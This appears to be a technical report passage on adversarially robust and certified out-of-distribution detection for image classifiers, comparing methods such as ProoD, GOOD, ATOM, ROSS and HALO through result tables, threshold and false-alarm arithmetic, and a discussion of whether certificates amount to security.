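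A classifier trained to resist attacks on class labels can also be a strong baseline for OOD detection. Meinke and colleagues took one from RobustBench, a public benchmark of adversarially robust classifiers, and combined it with ProoD's discriminator. Without the discriminator, its AUCs under attack at 0.01 were 75.3% on CIFAR-100, 84.0% on house numbers and 82.9% on classrooms, much higher than those of either version of ATOM. But its accuracy is only 87.35%, and its clean AUC on CIFAR-100 is 82.7%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary network.

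In ALOE's tests, by contrast, a network trained only on perturbed ID images accepted 98.44% of attacked OOD images. The results may not conflict, because that test used a fixed threshold and also attacked the ID images.

### Later empirical defences

Many recent detectors work on an already trained network. Stoica and colleagues, who proposed ROSS in 2026, cite two systematic demonstrations that such detectors remain vulnerable. These are *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* and *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, a 2024 workshop paper by Lorenz and colleagues.

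Some of these detectors themselves perturb the input before scoring it. ODIN takes a small step that raises the score, because ID scores tend to rise more than OOD scores. PRO, from 2025, takes several steps that lower the score, because OOD scores tend to fall more. ROSS adds random noise and takes the median score.

Stoica and colleagues attacked ID and OOD images in separate experiments, with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives their results, averaged over six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The underlying scores are GEN, which is based on the entropy of the class probabilities, and fDBD, which is based on an estimate of the distance to the nearest class boundary.

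| Detector | AUC, ID scores lowered | FPR at 95% TPR, ID scores lowered | AUC, OOD scores raised | FPR at 95% TPR, OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.81% | 99.92% | 5.62% | 99.98% |
| GEN | 26.04% | 99.70% | 3.51% | 99.99% |
| PRO with GEN | 55.99% | 94.08% | 10.54% | 99.82% |
| fDBD | 35.54% | 97.25% | 17.86% | 99.64% |
| PRO with fDBD | 54.11% | 92.13% | 19.62% | 99.50% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 59.10% | 84.39% | 58.81% | 81.99% |

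PRO helps much more when the attacker lowers ID scores than when the attacker raises OOD scores. This is likely because PRO's own steps do little to lower an ID score that the attack has already lowered, but they still lower the scores of unattacked OOD images. Testing only attacks on ID images would therefore overstate PRO's benefit. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, PRO makes fDBD slightly worse when the attacker raises OOD scores, reducing its AUC from 30.40% to 28.38% at a radius of 4/255.

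ROSS avoids this imbalance, but it still accepts more than 80% of OOD images under both attacks. The reported gain of up to 40 points is relative to other perturbation-based methods, such as PRO. Stoica and colleagues don't test ATOM or ALOE.

These tests are also weaker than those of GOOD and ProoD, because the main attack targets the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which averaging gradients over noisy copies helped only when the noise was at least 0.5. They also tried gradient-free attacks, which could not reliably defeat ROSS within 8/255. No experiment perturbs ID and OOD images together, so performance under a combined attack could be considerably worse.

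Taking more steps does not make up for these gaps. RODEO's tests include 1,000 steps of PGD, but in a flat region the gradient is no more informative at the last step than at the first. A convincing test of a new defence needs the right target and varied starting points. It should also include a detector like GOOD80, whose certificate and earlier attack results can reveal that the search is weak.

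## Setting the threshold and reading what a guarantee covers

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a deployed detector has to accept or reject each one, so it needs a threshold. The operator can set one without any OOD data by scoring ID images that weren't used in training and choosing the threshold that accepts 95% of them. A network is usually more confident on its training images, so using those would set the threshold too high, and the detector would reject more than 5% of new ID inputs.

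Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating a model on held-out data, gives the probability that the detector rejects an ID input. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score among $n$ held-out images. If future ID inputs come from the same source, a new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among the others, so it falls below the threshold and is rejected with probability $k/(n+1)$. For $n=1000$ and $k=50$, that is 4.995%. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) notes. Good and poor detectors both reject about 5% of ID inputs and differ only in how many OOD inputs they accept.

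The 5% rejection rate is an average over possible sets of held-out images. For any one set of 1,000 images, the true rate usually lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, causing 495 false alarms. Of the 100 OOD inputs, the number it accepts equals the false positive rate in percent.

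The ProoD detector for CIFAR-10 has a clean false positive rate of 9.1% on house numbers, so it would accept about 9 of the 100 OOD inputs and reject the other 91. It would raise 586 alarms in total, and fewer than one in six would be genuine. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, about one alarm in 56 would be genuine. People who check alarms by hand will be tempted to stop when so few are genuine.

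Accepting 99% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms to 99, but the lower threshold would also let more OOD inputs through. If it let ten more through, the change would be worthwhile only when accepting an OOD input does less than about 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. The usual 95% is a convention for comparing detectors, and an operator who knows the harm from each kind of error has no reason to keep it.

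ProoD accepts all 100 house numbers when an attacker perturbs every one, and about 18 of the 100 when the attacker perturbs only ten. The operator rarely knows what share of the inputs an attacker has perturbed, so a limit that holds for every input would be very useful.

### Certified false positive rates

The certified false positive rate is the share of OOD images whose certified limit reaches the threshold. Meinke and colleagues report it in an appendix to the ProoD paper, together with the clean and attacked rates. The table gives some of their results, in percent, at a radius of 0.01, with the GAUC for comparison.

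| Detector | ID dataset | OOD dataset | Clean | Attacked | Certified | GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65.1 | 84.8 | 100 | 47.1 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 6.0 | 24.7 | 100 | 70.6 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 46.1 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100 | 58.3 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 67.4 |
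| Discriminator alone | CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 76.7 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 71.5 |
| Discriminator alone | Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 51.0 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 89.3 |

GOOD80 has a GAUC of 70.6% on classrooms, but none of the classroom images is certifiably rejected at this threshold. The attack got only 24.7% of them accepted, so the true worst-case acceptance rate is somewhere between 24.7% and 100%. Attacks push nearly every OOD image over ProoD's threshold, so its worst-case rate is close to 100% and a tighter certificate couldn't help.

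On Restricted ImageNet, Meinke and colleagues' discriminator has certified false positive rates of 65.2% for flowers, 67.8% for aircraft and 63.7% for cars, so it provably rejects about a third of the photographs whatever the attacker does within the radius. They are therefore slightly too pessimistic about it when they conclude that non-trivial bounds on the adversarial false positive rate are "beyond all current methods, including ProoD". However, the discriminator can't assign images to classes, and it accepts more than half of the photographs even without an attack.

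An operator could run both tests and accept an input only if the discriminator's confidence and ProoD's combined confidence each exceed their own threshold. This would accept at most 0.5% of clean aircraft images and at most 67.8% in the worst case. The two tests may reject different ID inputs, so false alarms in the example could rise from 495 to as many as 990.

### How a good GAUC hides a useless rate

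The shape of the ROC curve explains this. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under it. The false positive rate at 95% TPR depends on just one point near the top of the curve, and the least confident ID images determine that point.

A hypothetical detector gives 75% of ID images a confidence above 0.60 and 95% a confidence of at least 0.50. Every OOD image has a certified upper limit of exactly 0.60. The certified curve rises vertically to a true positive rate of 75% at a false positive rate of zero, then runs horizontally to the right-hand edge, so the GAUC is 75%. Accepting 95% of ID images, however, requires a threshold of 0.50, which is below every certified limit, so the certified false positive rate is 100%. A threshold just above 0.60 would guarantee that every OOD image in the ball is rejected, but it would also reject 2,475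 of 9,900 ID inputs.

This can happen without an attack. The discriminator for Restricted ImageNet has a clean AUC of 81.0% against blurred noise, but at the 95% threshold it accepts all of the noise images.

The general relation follows from counting pairs. Let $F$ be the false positive rate at 95% TPR. The 5% of ID inputs below the threshold lose to every OOD input above it, and the other 95% beat every OOD input below it, so

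$$0.95\,(1-F)\ \le\ \mathrm{AUC}\ \le\ 1-0.05\,F.$$

With $F=1$, the AUC can be anything from 0 to 95%. Rearranging the right-hand inequality gives $F\le 20\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})$, which limits $F$ only when the AUC is above 95%. None of ProoD's guaranteed AUCs is that high.

GOOD100's guarantees are useful when house numbers are the ID data. With CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, its GAUC of 97.3% implies a certified false positive rate of at most 54%. For classrooms, 98.9% implies at most 22%, and for uniform noise, 99.8% implies at most 4%. Useful certified rates are possible when the ID data differ clearly from everything else, even at a radius of 0.03. The limit Meinke and colleagues describe still seems to hold for CIFAR and natural photographs.

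### Certified rates after ProoD

DISTRO, which adds a diffusion denoiser to ProoD, did not lower the certified rate. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* reports an average certified rate for $\ell_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10 of 100% for both methods with ProoD's released networks. After retraining, it was 91.9% for ProoD and 99.96% for DISTRO. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, both stayed at 100%. On CIFAR-10 with the released networks, the rate under attack fell from 86.49% for ProoD to 34.56% for DISTRO, but random noise in the denoiser makes that attack less reliable.

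GOOD's average certified rate of 72.45% in the same comparison looks more encouraging, but two of the eight test sets are synthetic noise. If GOOD provably rejected all of the noise, its average over the other six would be 96.6%.

The comparison also lists a certified rate of 0% for the retrained ATOM network, which can't be right. ATOM has no certificate, and a certified rate can never be lower than the attacked rate on the same images. The attack got 51.56% of the OOD images accepted. The paper's $\ell_2$ rates don't settle the question either, because the paper counts uncertified images as rejected when computing them, as it does for its $\ell_2$ GAUC.

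A 1-Lipschitz network can also provide guarantees, because its score can't change by more than the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses this property to compute a certified AUC directly from the clean scores. If an attacker may change both inputs by $\epsilon$, their ranking can't change when their clean scores differ by more than $2\epsilon$. The same property gives a certified false positive rate at any threshold $\tau$, which is the share of OOD inputs with a clean score of at least $\tau-\epsilon$. But these networks learn what is normal from a single class, and a certified AUC for that task is of little use for judging a ten-class classifier at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01.

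### Changes outside the ball

A certificate at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01 covers only changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value. Darkening a photograph by 5% lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.95, a change five times the limit. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value at a sharp edge by almost 1. A person would barely notice either change. Rotations, blur, fog and stickers also usually change some pixel values by more than 0.01, as do most of the corruptions that Chen and colleagues used to test ATOM.

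*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) guarantees detection of adversarial examples only when the perturbation exceeds a minimum size, whereas a ball certificate covers perturbations up to a maximum size. The paper's test measures how far an input lies from its nearest training example inside the network. The two guarantees could complement each other, but only if their ranges meet and both use the same measure of distance.

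Even inside the ball, the usefulness of the guarantee depends on the bound for the particular image. ProoD provides a proven upper bound on confidence for every OOD image, including one it has never seen, but the bound for a new image may be 0.9. Test results can estimate how often this happens for images from the same source. The Restricted ImageNet tests used 400 images per OOD dataset, so sampling error alone gives the 65.2% for flowers a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way. The rate could be quite different for photographs from another source.

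A certificate may also cover false alarms, in which the detector rejects ID inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms for a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives. In one test, the attacker moved every outlier's features towards those of its nearest ID example, and false alarms fell. Accepting a disguised outlier isn't a false alarm, so the limit holds however many the detector accepts. The paper calls its false-alarm rate the "FPR", which in this report means the rate of accepted OOD inputs, so a reader could mistake what the limit covers.

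### The input that arrives

Researchers compute a GAUC from balls around clean images they know are OOD. An operator has only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have altered, so the operator can't put a ball around the original.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and a clean mailbox picture has a confidence of 0.30. If the certified upper limit around that picture is 0.55, the detector will reject every version within the radius, and the operator doesn't need to compute anything. If the limit is 0.80, an attacker may find a version with a confidence of 0.70, which the detector will accept. The operator can't detect this by computing a new upper limit around the received picture, because every accepted input scores above the threshold and its upper limit is at least as high as its score.

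A lower limit on the score would help. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is symmetric, so if the received picture lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, the original also lies within $\epsilon$ of the received picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set that must contain the clean original the inverse ball. They describe the standard rule for classifiers as using a prediction if the certificate holds over that set and abstaining otherwise. For a detector, this means accepting an input only if the score provably stays above 0.60 throughout the ball. The attacked mailbox then can't pass, because the ball around it contains the original, which scores 0.30.

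The rule also rejects genuine ID inputs whose lower limit is too loose. GOOD and ProoD train for narrow bounds around outliers but not around ID images, so the operator might have to reject most of the traffic. Smoothing can also provide lower limits, but it considerably reduces coverage. Ordinary smoothing certified the class of about 70% of ImageNet images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14. At that rate, abstaining on the rest would leave about 2,970 of 9,900 clean ID inputs without an answer, six times the 495 false alarms at the usual threshold.

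A stable score does not make the decision correct either. If the detector gives an unperturbed picture of a mailbox a confidence of 0.75, and never gives nearby pictures less than 0.70, the original picture passes this stricter test as well.

### Protecting in-distribution inputs

The figure of 495 false alarms holds only if nobody tampers with the ID inputs. ATOM and ProoD don't train against such tampering, and an attacker who can perturb real traffic signs could make the detector reject nearly all of them. When Franco and colleagues attacked ID images from CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, ATOM's accuracy was 0%. They explain that any slight perturbation triggers its outlier output. ACET kept an accuracy of 69.01%, although it doesn't train on perturbed ID images either. A false alarm may be the safer error, but an attacker who can keep causing false alarms can hold a vehicle in its safe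 state and stop it from working.

*HALO* trains against attacks on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution inputs. It adapts TRADES, a training method for classifiers that penalises the difference between a network's outputs on a clean input and on its worst perturbation. It also trains on helper examples, which are images with the perturbation doubled, labelled with the class an ordinary network predicts before the doubling. These discourage the network from keeping its output constant far beyond the radius, which would reduce clean accuracy. Across a standard benchmark, HALO's average AUC was 8.99 points above the next best method when the attack changed ID inputs, and 5.44 points above when it changed both kinds. These gains were measured only against the attacks tried, and no certificate guarantees them.

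An operator can also protect the class labels by combining ProoD's discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier. The classifier Meinke and colleagues used labels 58.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at 8/255. The combination keeps that accuracy but has lower GAUCs than ProoD, 10.3% to 18.8% compared with 38.2% to 58.3%.

The clean accuracy of this combination is 87.35%, compared with 94.99% for ProoD, which means about 756 more wrong labels among 9,900 ID inputs before the detector rejects anything. The attacked accuracy of 58.5% measures only whether the label is correct. An attacker can leave the label "truck" unchanged and still lower its probability until the detector rejects the picture, so 58.5% isn't the share of attacked images that the whole system accepts and labels correctly.

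Robust conformal prediction could protect the acceptance rate itself. The operator replaces each held-out image's clean score with a certified lower limit over its ball, and sets the threshold so that 95% of these limits reach it. The detector then accepts about 95% of ID inputs even under attack, provided that they come from the same source as the held-out images. But this lowers the threshold, which makes it easier for every OOD input to be accepted. If the lower limits are loose, the detector could accept almost everything.

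### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. They point out that a certified radius is a distance within which the prediction can't change, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The prediction may already be wrong, so a successfully attacked input can have a certificate too. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75, and so certifies every input despite having learned nothing.

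Part of this objection doesn't apply to the measures used for OOD detection. A detector that rejects everything would have perfect limits around OOD inputs, but it would not meet the requirement to accept 95% of ID inputs. A detector that gives every input the same confidence gets a GAUC of 0. The tests also use images known to be OOD, so a low limit means the decision is right. The objection applies in full in deployment, where nobody knows whether an input is OOD.

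Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because someone who can see the certified radius for each input knows where not to search. They recommend showing the radius only to people with trusted access to the model. They also note that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible changes. A radius of 0.01, for example, does not cover attacks at 8/255 (about 0.031), which are also hard to see.

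They worry more about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may drop its other defences, resulting in "security theater". They accept that even partial protection helps, but doubt that the benefit will outweigh the false confidence.

Most of ATOM's reported robustness disappeared under a stronger attack, whereas no new attack can lower ProoD's GAUCs as long as the images and the radius stay the same. Any defence can create false confidence, but a proved limit with a stated radius seems a better basis for confidence than an untested assumption about attacks.

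The two sides disagree less about what an operator should do. Cullen and colleagues think a certificate now gives reliable information only when it is absent, and Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a rule that uses this information by abstaining when the certificate fails. The two sides still disagree about how often real attackers stay inside the ball, and experiments that generate every perturbation within a fixed radius can't answer that.
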